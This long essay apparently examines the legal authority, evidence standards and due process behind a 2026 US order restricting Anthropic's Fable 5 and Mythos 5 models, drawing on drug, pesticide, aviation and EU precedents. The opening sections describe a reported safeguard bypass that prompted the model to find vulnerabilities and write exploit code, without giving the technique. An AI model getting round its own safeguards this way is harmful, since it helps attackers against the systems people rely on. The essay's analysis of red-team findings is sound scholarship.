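# Government Restriction of a Commercial AI Model on an Unvalidated Capability Claim, and the Due Process It Requires

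## The question and the legal terms it depends on

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a private letter (the June order) barring it from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government to be worried about a safeguard bypass, which is a way of getting Fable 5 to do what its developer's protections are meant to block, in this case helping with computer attacks. The government published neither its evidence nor its reasons, and lifted the controls on 30 June.

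Governments often pull dangerous products off the market. This case was unusual because the danger rested on a capability claim, a statement that an AI model can do a particular thing, and nobody independent had publicly validated it. To validate a claim, someone other than the claimant has to confirm it by a stated method that others could repeat. When may a state restrict a commercial model without such validation, and what does it owe the people it restricts?

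The question has three parts: whether the government had legal authority to act, whether its evidence was good enough, and whether its procedure was fair. Much of the confusion about the events of June came from treating these as one question. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, published three days after the letter, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) concluded that the authority was plausible, the facts were contested, and the letter set no standard that anyone could apply.

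A hypothetical case shows that authority, evidence and procedure are separate questions. Suppose a statute lets a safety agency suspend the sale of any software that can remotely unlock hospital drug cabinets. Two university laboratories test a small firm's maintenance program, and each gets the cabinets open nine times out of ten. The agency orders the firm to stop selling the program at midnight, gives no reason and refuses to take the firm's calls. The agency has authority and strong evidence, but its procedure is terrible. If it instead gives the firm a month's warning, a hearing and detailed written reasons, but its only evidence is a competitor's video, the procedure is fine and the evidence is weak. If the program opens hotel safes but not drug cabinets, the statute doesn't authorize a suspension, however strong the evidence or fair the procedure.

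The failures also require different fixes. An agency can fix a bad procedure by starting again and weak evidence by running a better test, but only the legislature can grant authority the agency lacks. Winning on one question doesn't settle the others, so later proof that the program is lethal would not change the fact that the firm never got its hearing.

### Who makes the claim

The developer is usually the first to make a claim about its model's capabilities, and its interest in that claim can reverse within weeks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had repeatedly described its Mythos-class models as superhuman hackers, too dangerous for general release. Frightening claims can be good for business, and Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to list its shares. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's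 AI adviser, had accused it of "fear-mongering" to get regulation written in its favour. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, took the milder view that hype for investors and real fear of catastrophe have coexisted inside the AI companies since at least 2019.

Once a government threatens to take a product off the market, the developer gains from claiming less capability rather than more. In June Anthropic argued that the bypass had turned up only minor flaws. This conflicts less than it appears to with larger claims about capability, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards around it. A reader has to check whether a claim is about what the model can do or what a customer can get it to do.

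A rival gains by overstating the danger of someone else's model. A customer's interest is less clear. Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass, was among the first companies to get Mythos, but it had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. An investor loses money when a government shuts down its investment, which makes Amazon's warning somewhat more credible. But a large cloud provider also has reason to over-warn, since it would look much worse if it had kept quiet before an attack. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials. It does not name them, so outsiders cannot weigh their interests.

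Outside testers have a reason to overstate their findings, because striking ones build their reputations, but also a reason to understate them, because they need developers to keep giving them access. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with Amazon's report. She may be right, but she had read the report because Anthropic, one side in the dispute, chose to give it to her.

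A government laboratory seems a natural judge of capability claims and may see intelligence that nobody else can, but it also has its own interests. Finding a grave threat justifies its budget, while a reassuring finding keeps companies willing to submit models voluntarily. The US laboratory for this work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, an awkward finding for their own department. Intelligence agencies may also want a capability for themselves. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the administration had opposed wider civilian access to Mythos while the National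 Security Agency kept using it.

### A ladder of evidence

Every possible claimant has a stake, so it is better to examine the test behind the claim. The evidence can be ranked in four levels.

The weakest support for a capability claim is bare assertion, where someone says the model can do something but offers no evidence. An Anthropic source told Axios that when officials first called to demand the models' removal, they cited a "national security threat" and gave no details.

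The next level is a single demonstration, in which someone gets the model to perform the task once and shows the result. Amazon's report reached at least this level. Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 into identifying a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. A demonstration proves that something is possible, but it doesn't show how often the prompting works, how much skill it took, or whether the flaws were already public.

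A repeated test with a stated method answers some of that. The tester fixes the model version, the prompts, the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success, so that someone else can run the same test and get roughly the same rate. Anthropic's statement that its improved filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases is the right kind of claim for this level of evidence, but it counts as validated only once someone else can reproduce it. Repetition also doesn't fix a badly chosen test. As RUSI pointed out, the companies themselves concede that many of their evaluations are harmless stand-ins for real attacks, and that results change with the software around the model.

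The top level is comparison, in which the tester gives the same task to other models that anyone can already use. Anthropic did this and found that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that all eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not reduce an attacker's ability to do those particular things. Comparison matters most for regulation because a restriction is useful only to the extent that attackers can't get the same help elsewhere.

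This result has two limitations. Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product, so it is a claimant's test, however high it ranks on the ladder. The comparison also covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. A filter that fails on an easy task might also fail on a hard one, and hard tasks are where the model underneath Fable 5 is supposed to be far ahead of other models. Haiku's ability to do the easy task doesn't show whether the filter would fail on hard ones. Anthropic answers that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but checking this would require trying the same technique on many different targets.

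Anthropic's draft scale for rating bypasses, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, scores these points separately. One score measures how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, and another measures how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique unlocks. The other two measure how easily someone could turn the bypass into an attack and how easily they could learn the technique. When it presented the draft, Anthropic conceded that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act".

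A government that faces a plausible catastrophe can't always wait for the strongest evidence, but some checks can be done quickly. Anthropic included a first version of its comparison in the statement it published on the day of the order, which suggests that a basic check of this kind takes hours or days rather than months.

### What the legal words mean

Due process is the US constitutional rule that government may not take liberty or property without fair procedure, chiefly notice and a chance to answer. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 puts much of that rule into practice for federal agencies. Its text, reproduced in *Administrative Practice and Procedure*, separates the three questions. A court can set aside an agency's action because it exceeds the agency's statutory power, because the agency skipped a required procedure, or, after a formal hearing, because substantial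 evidence does not support it.

How much procedure the government owes depends first on whether it is making a rule for everyone or an order to one party. Requiring an export licence for any model that passes a certain test is a rule, while requiring Anthropic to get one for two specific models looks like an order. *Informal Administrative Adjudication* (Harrington and Sheffner, 2021), a primer written for Congress, traces the distinction to two Supreme Court cases about property taxes in Denver. In *Londoner* (1908), the city charged a particular tax to the residents of one district, and the Court held that they should have had a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic* (1915), the authorities raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city, and the Court required no hearing. The owners in *Londoner* were few and, in the Court's words, "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".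 The distinction has a political logic, because a whole city can vote out the people who taxed it, but a single company has no such protection.

The June order names one company and two products, so it resembles *Londoner*, but that doesn't settle the matter. Harrington and Sheffner cite *Anaconda v. Ruckelshaus*, in which a federal appeals court let the Environmental Protection Agency issue a regulation for one company without a trial-type hearing because many other people had a stake in the outcome. A government lawyer could make the same argument about a model with hundreds of millions of users.

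**Notice** means telling the affected party what the government proposes, and on what basis, early enough for the party to respond. Before an agency withdraws a licence, the APA ordinarily requires written notice and a chance to "demonstrate or achieve compliance". It makes an exception where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. An agency restricting a supposedly dangerous model will nearly always invoke safety.

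A **statement of reasons** has to explain why the government acted, not just cite a legal provision. After the letter leaked, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that the June order cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses without explaining which of those uses the models made possible. Michael Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* listed three explanations then in circulation: a South Korean telecommunications company's access to Mythos, Anthropic's older quarrel with the Pentagon, and the bypass. Anthropic needed to know which was the reason to decide whether to cut off a customer, go to court or fix a filter. By Sacks's account, officials had asked it to repair the bypass or pull the model, so it had some indication. But a court or the public can't easily examine a reason given by telephone, and an agency can easily change it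 later.

A **hearing** is a chance to answer before someone who can still change the decision. It can happen entirely on paper. In 1975 the federal judge Henry Friendly drew up an influential list of its elements, which Ballotpedia's *Learning Journey* reproduces. The list begins with an unbiased tribunal and includes the right to know the opposing evidence. The hearing usually has to come before a final order takes effect, but courts have allowed exceptions. Justia's *Procedural Due Process*, an annotated guide to the Fifth Amendment, describes one from 1944, when the Supreme Court upheld wartime rent limits that landlords could challenge in court only after the limits took effect. A later hearing is a decent substitute when the government can compensate for the loss, but a poor one when a company has lost a few weeks' lead in a fast-moving market.

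The **burden of proof** decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. At a formal APA hearing it falls on whoever proposes the order, usually the agency. A licence requirement tends to reverse this in practice, because the company has to apply and persuade the government before it can proceed. For AI models, who bears the burden could decide the whole case. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, but Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to bypasses. If that is right, no developer could meet a burden of proving that no bypass exists. Placing the burden on the government would instead require it to prove that a known bypass adds real danger, for which it would need something like the comparison test.

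**Judicial review** is a court's check on what the agency did. Federal law normally presumes that it is available, but export controls are an exception. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), printed in the U.S. Code as *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts functions under the act from most of the APA, including the sections on notice, hearings and court review. Most of the APA rules above therefore don't bind the June order, though they are still a standard to compare it against. The Constitution does bind it, through a test that weighs the private interest, the risk of error and the burden on government. Courts can also use ultra vires review, which asks whether an official acted wholly outside the power that a statute gives. Under either approach, it is hard to get a court to review the evidence. According to Justia's guide, courts' review of legal questions is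 settled where constitutional rights are at stake, but their review of an agency's factual findings has long been controversial. Whether Fable 5 was dangerous may therefore be the hardest of the three questions to get before a judge.

**Classified information** is material that the government keeps secret because disclosure could damage national security. This secrecy conflicts with the right to know the opposing evidence, because a company can't rebut evidence it hasn't seen. The usual compromise is an unclassified summary that gives the company the substance of the evidence so that it can reply. If the legal threshold is also secret, a company can't tell in advance whether there will be a case against it. The executive order of 2 June 2026 on voluntary government previews of new models uses a classified threshold, whereas RUSI notes that the EU's AI Office evaluates models under published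 legal powers.

Secrecy explains only part of the silence in June. The government may have held intelligence it could not share, but the report at the centre of the dispute came from a private company, and Anthropic had read it and passed it to an outside expert.

### Who else an order reaches

Due process protects people with a liberty or property interest at stake, and the developer is rarely the only one. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. Its complaint asserts a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). With that wording, Legion is trying to turn a customer's inconvenience into a property interest that a court will recognise.

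The order explicitly covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom had built the models. Non-citizens inside the United States have some due-process protection, but users abroad have little or none, however heavily they depend on the product. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to both models while evaluating them, so the order interrupted some of the independent testing that could have validated or refuted the capability claim it was based on.

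The people a restriction is meant to protect take no part in the proceeding either. A hospital or bank that an attacker might have hit with Fable 5's help would never learn that the order had protected it. Their interest is the best argument for letting a government act early, and it is also why the quality of the evidence matters to others besides the company that makes the model.

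## Product-safety law to 2025: acting before the evidence is complete

American regulators have long been able to stop a product before anyone has proved it harmful, and sometimes before its maker has had a hearing. Congress wrote these powers one industry at a time, and they vary widely, but most let the regulator act first if it makes a specific finding of danger, then require it to hear the company soon afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted that sequence in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), so most disputes since have been about what counts as a finding.

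### Going to a judge, or acting first

For ordinary consumer goods, the regulator usually has to persuade someone else before it can stop sales. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can sue in federal district court over an "imminently hazardous" product, which the U.S. Code defines as one that poses an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. The judge can then order a recall or any temporary relief the danger requires. Congress set no numerical threshold, and the Commission doesn't have to weigh costs against benefits before it sues.

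The Commission can order a recall for a lesser danger, a "substantial product hazard", without going to a judge, but it must normally give the manufacturer a trial-type hearing first. Under the recall provisions of the U.S. Code, it considers factors such as the pattern of the defect, the number of faulty items sold and the severity of the risk. If it can't wait for the hearing to finish, it can ask a court to halt sales for up to 30 days at a time. It can skip the hearing only if it has already sued over the product as an imminent hazard, and it must withdraw its stop-sale order if the court finds no such hazard. The recall notice normally has to give the reasons for the action and the number of known injuries and deaths, which is more explanation than the public got about the June order.

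For medical devices, the order to stop distribution comes before the hearing. The U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies* requires the health secretary to order an immediate stop if the secretary finds a "reasonable probability" that a device would cause death or serious harm to health. The manufacturer gets an informal hearing within 10 days. The secretary must cancel the order if the grounds are inadequate, and can order a full recall only after the manufacturer has had the chance for a hearing. Under its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets the company consult it before the order is issued. For food, the U.S. Code allows only two days between the order and the hearing.

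The secretary needs to show only a reasonable probability, which is well short of proof, but must still make a claim about a particular device and a particular kind of injury. The manufacturer can try to show within ten days that the claim is wrong.

### Phenformin

The power over medicines is looser. A 1962 amendment to the main American food and drug statute, *P.L. 75–717* (1938), lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval immediately on finding "an imminent hazard to the public health". The secretary must give prompt notice and offer an expedited hearing, but the statute sets no deadline in days. The secretary cannot delegate the decision. No secretary used the power in its first fifteen years.

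Phenformin was a pill that lowered blood sugar in adult diabetics who did not depend on insulin. It could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half the people who developed it. In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended withdrawing the drug from the market. In April 1977 the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned the government to suspend it. The FDA held a public hearing on the petition on 13 May, a week after it began the ordinary withdrawal process. On 25 July the health secretary, Joseph Califano, ordered the suspension and allowed 90 days to wind down general sales.

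In his order, Califano cited an FDA staff estimate, based on manufacturers' data, foreign research and hospital reports, that between 0.25 and 4 of every 1,000 users developed lactic acidosis each year. Half of the cases were fatal, which meant 0.125 to 2 deaths a year per 1,000 users, or 4 to 60 deaths a month nationally (implying roughly 370,000 users). The ordinary process would take another six to twelve months, and Califano estimated in the order that 10 to 700 people could die in that time. Multiplying the monthly figures by six and twelve gives 24 to 720, and the court didn't explain in its opinion why the order's lower figure was 10.

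The top of the death-rate range was sixteen times the bottom, so the estimate was very rough. But even the bottom was five times the rate for other widely used drugs known to kill some patients when doctors used them properly. A rough estimate can support a decision if both ends of its range lead to the same decision.

Seven doctors and six patients sued to stop the suspension. In October 1977, federal judge Corcoran refused to block it in *Memorandum and Order*. The plaintiffs had argued that an "imminent" hazard meant a crisis, and that this was hardly one, since the FDA had long held much of the data. Corcoran disagreed, finding it enough that serious harm was substantially likely to occur before the ordinary process could realistically finish. He also accepted the tests Califano had used: the severity and likelihood of harm in the meantime, the risk to patients of losing the drug suddenly,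 the chance that the FDA would eventually withdraw it anyway, and whether a milder measure would be enough.

In *Forsham v. Califano*, Corcoran reviewed the evidence lightly, asking whether Califano had drawn a rational connection between the facts and the decision. He held that disagreement among respectable scientists did not make the decision arbitrary. He also found that the statute clearly allowed suspension before a hearing, though his footnotes record that four of the thirteen plaintiffs had already testified at the May hearing and three more had sent written comments.

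Corcoran refused to give the government final judgment because important facts were still in dispute. He noted that the suspension would arguably be arbitrary if the plaintiffs later proved the death estimates baseless. Califano had published those estimates, so the plaintiffs knew what they had to disprove.

One of Corcoran's rulings seems to weaken the case for comparison tests. The plaintiffs argued that other drugs on sale might be just as dangerous, and Corcoran replied that Califano was free to start with phenformin. A regulator could give the same answer to a developer whose rivals sell equally capable models. But the analogy is weak, because taking phenformin off the market protected its users even if other dangerous drugs stayed on sale, whereas an attacker who loses access to one model can switch to another.

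A later health secretary, Margaret Heckler, used the phenformin figures as a reason not to suspend two anti-inflammatory drugs. Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* reports that she refused a petition to suspend them, also from the Health Research Group. The group put the death rate at 25.3 per million users. The FDA adjusted the underlying English data to fit the American population and got 16, which Heckler compared with the rate for phenformin. The low estimate for phenformin had been 125 deaths per million users a year, so the gap is large even if the two rates don't cover exactly the same period.

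### Pesticides and the DCPA order

Congress set out the procedure in most detail for pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can cancel the registration a pesticide needs to be sold, but a contested cancellation can take years. In the meantime, the agency can suspend the registration to prevent an "imminent hazard". The Department of Justice has explained in a court brief that such a hazard exists when the risks of continued use during the cancellation proceedings would outweigh the benefits.

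The U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension* requires the EPA to send the manufacturer its findings before an ordinary suspension. The manufacturer then has five days to ask for a hearing, which must begin within five days of the request unless both sides agree to wait. After the evidence has been presented, the presiding officer has ten days to recommend a decision, and the head of the agency then has seven days to make it. If the EPA decides that an emergency leaves no time for a hearing first, it can suspend the registration immediately and hold the same hearing afterwards. The emergency order lapses unless the agency gives notice within 90 days that it intends to cancel the registration. The manufacturer can also go straight to a district court, which can put the emergency order on hold if the order was arbitrary or the agency broke its own procedures.

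Customers have much weaker rights. They can file briefs in the emergency hearing, but can challenge the order in district court at that stage only if the manufacturer agrees. A farmer who depends on the product can therefore lose the chance to sue if the company prefers to settle.

In August 2024 the EPA used the emergency power for the first time in almost 40 years, against DCPA, a weedkiller used mainly on crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. The EPA had been trying to get safety data from the only manufacturer, AMVAC, since 2013, when it demanded more than 20 studies (EPA, 2024). One of them, on how DCPA affects the thyroid before and after birth, was due by January 2016 but arrived in August 2022, four months after the agency threatened to suspend DCPA's registration over the missing data. The EPA suspended the registration in August 2023 because other studies were still missing,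 and lifted the suspension that November after AMVAC had sent enough data.

The thyroid study was the most important. The EPA explained in its order (Federal Register, 2024) that DCPA disturbed thyroid hormones in fetal rats at a dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day, while their mothers showed no thyroid harm at ten times that dose. The agency estimated that people handling the product could absorb up to 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day, more than twice the dose that affected the fetal rats. Some pregnant workers might be getting four to 20 times the amount it considered safe for an unborn child. Under the product labels, workers had to stay out of treated fields for 12 hours, but for many crops and tasks the fields remained unsafe for 25 days or more.

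This is good evidence by the standards of emergency regulation. It was a single study, but the EPA had specified the kind of study it wanted, and the company that submitted it stood to benefit from a different result. The evidence is weakest in the inference from rats to people, since the EPA did not identify any child whom DCPA had demonstrably harmed. The EPA explained that such a child would be hard to find because the damage might not show at birth, and years later nobody would be likely to connect it with a pesticide. A rule that required regulators to wait for identified victims would leave hazards like this one unregulated indefinitely.

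The word "emergency" is harder to defend, because the EPA had held the study for two years. In April 2024 it had also warned the public and said it intended to act. The agency answered, much as Corcoran had in 1977, that harm would continue while the ordinary process ran. AMVAC had promised to stop selling DCPA until the EPA approved new labels, but growers still had stocks and the agency couldn't enforce the promise.

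The EPA also considered how the suspension would affect growers. It found that growers of transplanted broccoli and cabbage had adequate alternatives, but growers of bok choy, kale and Californian leeks had few or none, and it still banned all use. AMVAC then voluntarily gave up its registrations, which the EPA called "a huge win for public health". FR Tracker, an index of federal notices, lists the final cancellation order on 23 October 2024, eleven weeks after the emergency order.

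### When the regulator knows too little

Chemicals law is the best evidence that a regulator can act without the kind of measurement available for phenformin and DCPA. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that wants to make a new chemical must notify the EPA at least 90 days in advance, and the agency must reach a conclusion about it. One permitted conclusion, according to the U.S. Code, is that the available information is "insufficient to permit a reasoned evaluation" of the chemical's effects. The EPA must then prohibit or limit the chemical, even without a toxicity result or an estimate of deaths.

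The EPA must tell each manufacturer in writing, no later than the day it issues the order, which determination the order rests on. The company then knows whether to dispute the toxicology, because the EPA thinks its chemical is dangerous, or to run the missing tests, because the EPA doesn't know whether it is. The EPA can also order those tests under a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code.

The EPA may restrict a new chemical only as far as necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk, but if it can't evaluate the risk, it has to guess how far that is, and a cautious official will err toward more restriction. Congress accepted this for new chemicals partly because delay does less harm before a chemical is on the market, when nobody has built a business around it.

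Once a chemical is on the market, the EPA can no longer use this power merely because it lacks information. In an emergency, the U.S. Code's *Imminent hazards* allows the agency to ask a district court to stop an existing chemical on the grounds that it is "imminently hazardous". An AI model that customers already use looks more like an existing chemical, although officials may know as little about it as about a new one. The chemicals statute is therefore a good precedent for holding back an untested model before release, but a weaker one for withdrawing it afterwards.

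In the early 1970s the FDA withdrew approval of DES, a hormone that farmers gave to cattle to make them grow, after tests found traces of it in meat. DES could cause cancer, and the Delaney Clause banned any residue of a cancer-causing animal drug in edible meat. Environmental Law Reporter's *Hess Clark Div Rhodia Inc v Food Drug Admin* summarises the appeal court's 1974 decision against the agency. The FDA had not yet approved the test method that found the residues, so it could not use the automatic ban. It had to rely on its general power over unsafe drugs, which required it to explain the risk, and it had not sufficiently investigated whether residues at the detected levels were dangerous.

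### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators can act on less evidence than any of these agencies. Federal aviation law lets the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issue immediate orders, with or without notice, if in their opinion there is a safety emergency. The FAA must then begin a proceeding at once, but the order does not expire automatically. Anyone with a substantial interest can ask a federal appeals court to review it, normally within 60 days.

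On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. China grounded the model on 11 March, and European regulators followed on 12 March. That day the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review had found no basis for a grounding.

He reversed himself on 13 March. The emergency order cited new information from the second crash's wreckage about the aircraft's configuration just after take-off, and refined satellite data on its flight path. Together these indicated similarities between the two accidents that justified investigating a possible shared cause. The FAA did not claim to know the cause, and it gave no probability of a third crash. The grounding lasted until November 2020.

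These grounds were modest but specific. Boeing, the airlines and foreign investigators could examine the same wreckage and tracking data, and other regulators had already reached the same decision. The FAA could also point to 346 deaths, while regulators acting on a hypothetical cyberattack will have no evidence of that kind.

After the first crash, FAA staff had estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, according to an analysis that a committee of the House of Representatives made public in December 2019. Despite this estimate, the agency relied on a warning to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the fleet only after a second crash, because the two flight paths were similar. Requiring a measurement gives outsiders something to check, but it doesn't ensure that officials will act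 on it in time.

### Precaution and reasons in Europe

The precautionary principle, a general doctrine of European Union law, lets authorities act against a serious risk before scientists have settled whether it is real. The leading judgment on its limits is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Pfizer was the only maker of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The fear was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, spread to people and make related antibiotics that hospitals needed ineffective. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern. The Council, which represents the member governments, banned it anyway in December 1998.

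The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that the Council did not have to wait for conclusive proof, or for anyone to fall ill, but could not act on a purely hypothetical risk based on conjecture. The data available at the time had to adequately support the existence of the risk, and the authorities needed a scientific risk assessment as thorough as the circumstances allowed. They could depart from their expert committee's opinion only if they gave reasons of at least equal scientific weight. The Council did so by drawing on parts of the committee's own report and on reports by other national and international bodies.

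On the same day the court decided a companion case, *Alpharma v Council*, about a different antibiotic. The Council had banned it without obtaining the committee's opinion. The court upheld that ban too, but said regulators could act without the experts' opinion only in exceptional circumstances and with other guarantees of scientific objectivity. The two judgments gave regulators wide discretion, but a bare assertion of danger would fail this test. A single demonstration might pass if officials explained in writing why it pointed to a wider risk.

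The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance adds procedural rights for everyday enforcement. An authority that takes any measure against a product must state the exact grounds for it and tell the company without delay what remedies it has. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. The EU AI Act extends these rights to providers of general-purpose AI models.

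### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Three years before the June order, a European regulator used privacy law to restrict a major AI service. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It held no prior hearing and published the order the next day. Its grounds were that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no apparent legal basis for training its models on the data, produced inaccurate information about people, and did not check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum age of 13. OpenAI had 20 days to report how it was addressing these problems.

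OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. The conditions included a notice explaining the data processing, a way for people to object to it, and an age check at registration. OpenAI met enough of them to restore the service on 28 April, about four weeks after the block.

The Garante had an easier task than a regulator assessing a capability claim. Anyone could open the website and see that it had no age check, whereas it takes expertise and access to find out whether a model can write a working exploit. Even so, because the Garante published its grounds, OpenAI knew what to fix and when it would have done enough. Outsiders could also judge whether shutting down a popular service was a proportionate response to a missing privacy notice, and many thought it wasn't.

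The dispute reached the courts when OpenAI appealed a €15 million fine that the Garante had announced in December 2024. In March 2025, almost two years after the service had returned to Italy, a court in Rome suspended the fine while the appeal went ahead.

### The regimes compared

The table sets out the emergency and ordinary powers side by side. "Before" and "after" refer to the moment when the restriction takes effect.

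| Regime | Trigger | What the regulator must show or state | Hearing | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer products, imminent hazard | Imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury | Enough to persuade a federal judge | In court | Set by the judge |
| US consumer products, recall | Defect or rule breach creating a substantial risk of injury | Finding of hazard; reasons and known injuries normally go in the recall notice | Trial-type, before | Interim court bans last up to 30 days, renewable |
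| US medicines | Imminent hazard to public health | The secretary's personal finding | Expedited, after | No fixed number of days |
| US medical devices | Reasonable probability of death or serious harm to health | Finding about the particular device | Informal, after | Hearing within 10 days |
| US pesticides, ordinary suspension | Imminent hazard while cancellation is pending | Findings sent to the manufacturer | Before, if the manufacturer asks within 5 days | Hearing normally starts within 5 days of the request; decision within 17 days of the close of evidence |
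| US pesticides, emergency suspension | Imminent hazard, with no time for a prior hearing | Findings of hazard and emergency | Expedited, after | Lapses after 90 days without a cancellation notice |
| US new chemicals | Unreasonable risk, or too little information to judge | Written notice of which determination applies | No trial-type hearing required before the order | 90-day review, extendable by up to 90 days |
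| US aircraft | Safety emergency requiring immediate action | The FAA head's opinion that an emergency exists | None required before; a proceeding must begin at once | No automatic expiry |
| EU products | Serious risk or breach of product rules | Exact grounds for the measure | At least 10 working days to respond before, or as soon as possible after if urgent | Prompt review of urgent measures |

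## Court rulings from 1950 to 2025 on government action with secret reasons

A regulator that suspends a drug or a pesticide eventually has to show the company its evidence, but officials who act on national-security grounds often want to keep theirs secret. American judges have settled on a compromise in which the government can sometimes act before a hearing and can withhold classified evidence, but normally has to give the company the unclassified evidence. Judges have been much less willing to assess the quality of the evidence.

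### Acting before the hearing

The leading case on government action before a hearing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950). In late 1948 federal officials seized shipments of a food supplement called Nutrilite eleven times in different parts of the country. The officials believed that a sales booklet misled buyers about what Nutrilite could cure. Nobody alleged that the supplement itself was harmful. The statute allowed multiple seizures only if the agency found probable cause to believe that a product was dangerous or its labelling seriously misleading. The agency made that finding without hearing from the distributor, Mytinger & Casselberry.

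The Court held that the distributor had no right to an earlier hearing. The finding only allowed the government to start a lawsuit, and a hearing during that lawsuit, where the government would have to prove its case to a judge, was enough. The majority accepted that seizures could badly damage a business before that hearing. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, pointing to the lower court's finding that officials had multiplied the seizures to harass the company.

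In *Ewing*, each seizure led to a court case in which the government had the burden of proof, so the ruling gives the government less freedom than it first appears to. When an agency instead sends an order directly to a company, no judge is involved unless the company sues, and the order usually stays in force during the lawsuit.

### Three factors and a racehorse

The modern test for how much procedure the government owes comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when a state agency sent him a questionnaire about his health in March 1972. After reading his answers and his doctors' reports, the agency told him by letter that it proposed to stop the payments, gave its reasons and invited a reply. He disputed its conclusion in writing, but the agency still stopped the payments. He argued that he should have had an oral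 hearing first.

The Court ruled against him after weighing three factors:

1. the private interest that the action affects;
2. the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would probably reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost, but he had still received reasons and a chance to answer them before the payments stopped.

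The Court applied the same test to a licence suspension three years later, in *Barry v. Barchi*. New York racing officials had suspended a harness-horse trainer, John Barchi, for 15 days after a laboratory found a drug in one of his horses. His private interest was substantial because he couldn't work during the suspension or make up the races he missed. The risk of error was fairly low because a laboratory test is good evidence that a horse had the drug in its body, though not that the trainer was to blame. The state had a strong interest in honest racing, which would suffer if a suspect trainer kept racing until his hearing. The Court concluded that New York could suspend him before holding a hearing.

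It still found the procedure unconstitutional, because state law set no deadline for the hearing afterwards. A trainer could easily serve his whole suspension before anyone heard his side. A short restriction therefore needs a hearing soon enough to be of use.

The test can be written as rough arithmetic, although judges rarely calculate it. An extra safeguard is worth having if the reduction in the chance of error, multiplied by the cost of an error to the licence holder, exceeds the cost of the safeguard to everyone else. The case for a hearing before the government acts is therefore stronger when the evidence is weak. Suppose a suspension costs a trainer $10,000, and an earlier hearing would halve the chance of a mistake. If the laboratory is wrong 2% of the time, the hearing saves an average of $100, which probably doesn't justify the delay. If the only evidence is a tip from a rival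 trainer, and such tips are wrong 40% of the time, the hearing saves an average of $2,000.

This balancing test is hard to apply in national security cases because the third factor, the government's interest, can overwhelm the other two. If officials say that a delay might kill thousands of people and that the evidence for this is secret, a judge has nothing definite to weigh against the company's loss. Courts have mainly dealt with this problem by treating classified and unclassified evidence separately.

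### The terrorist-list cases

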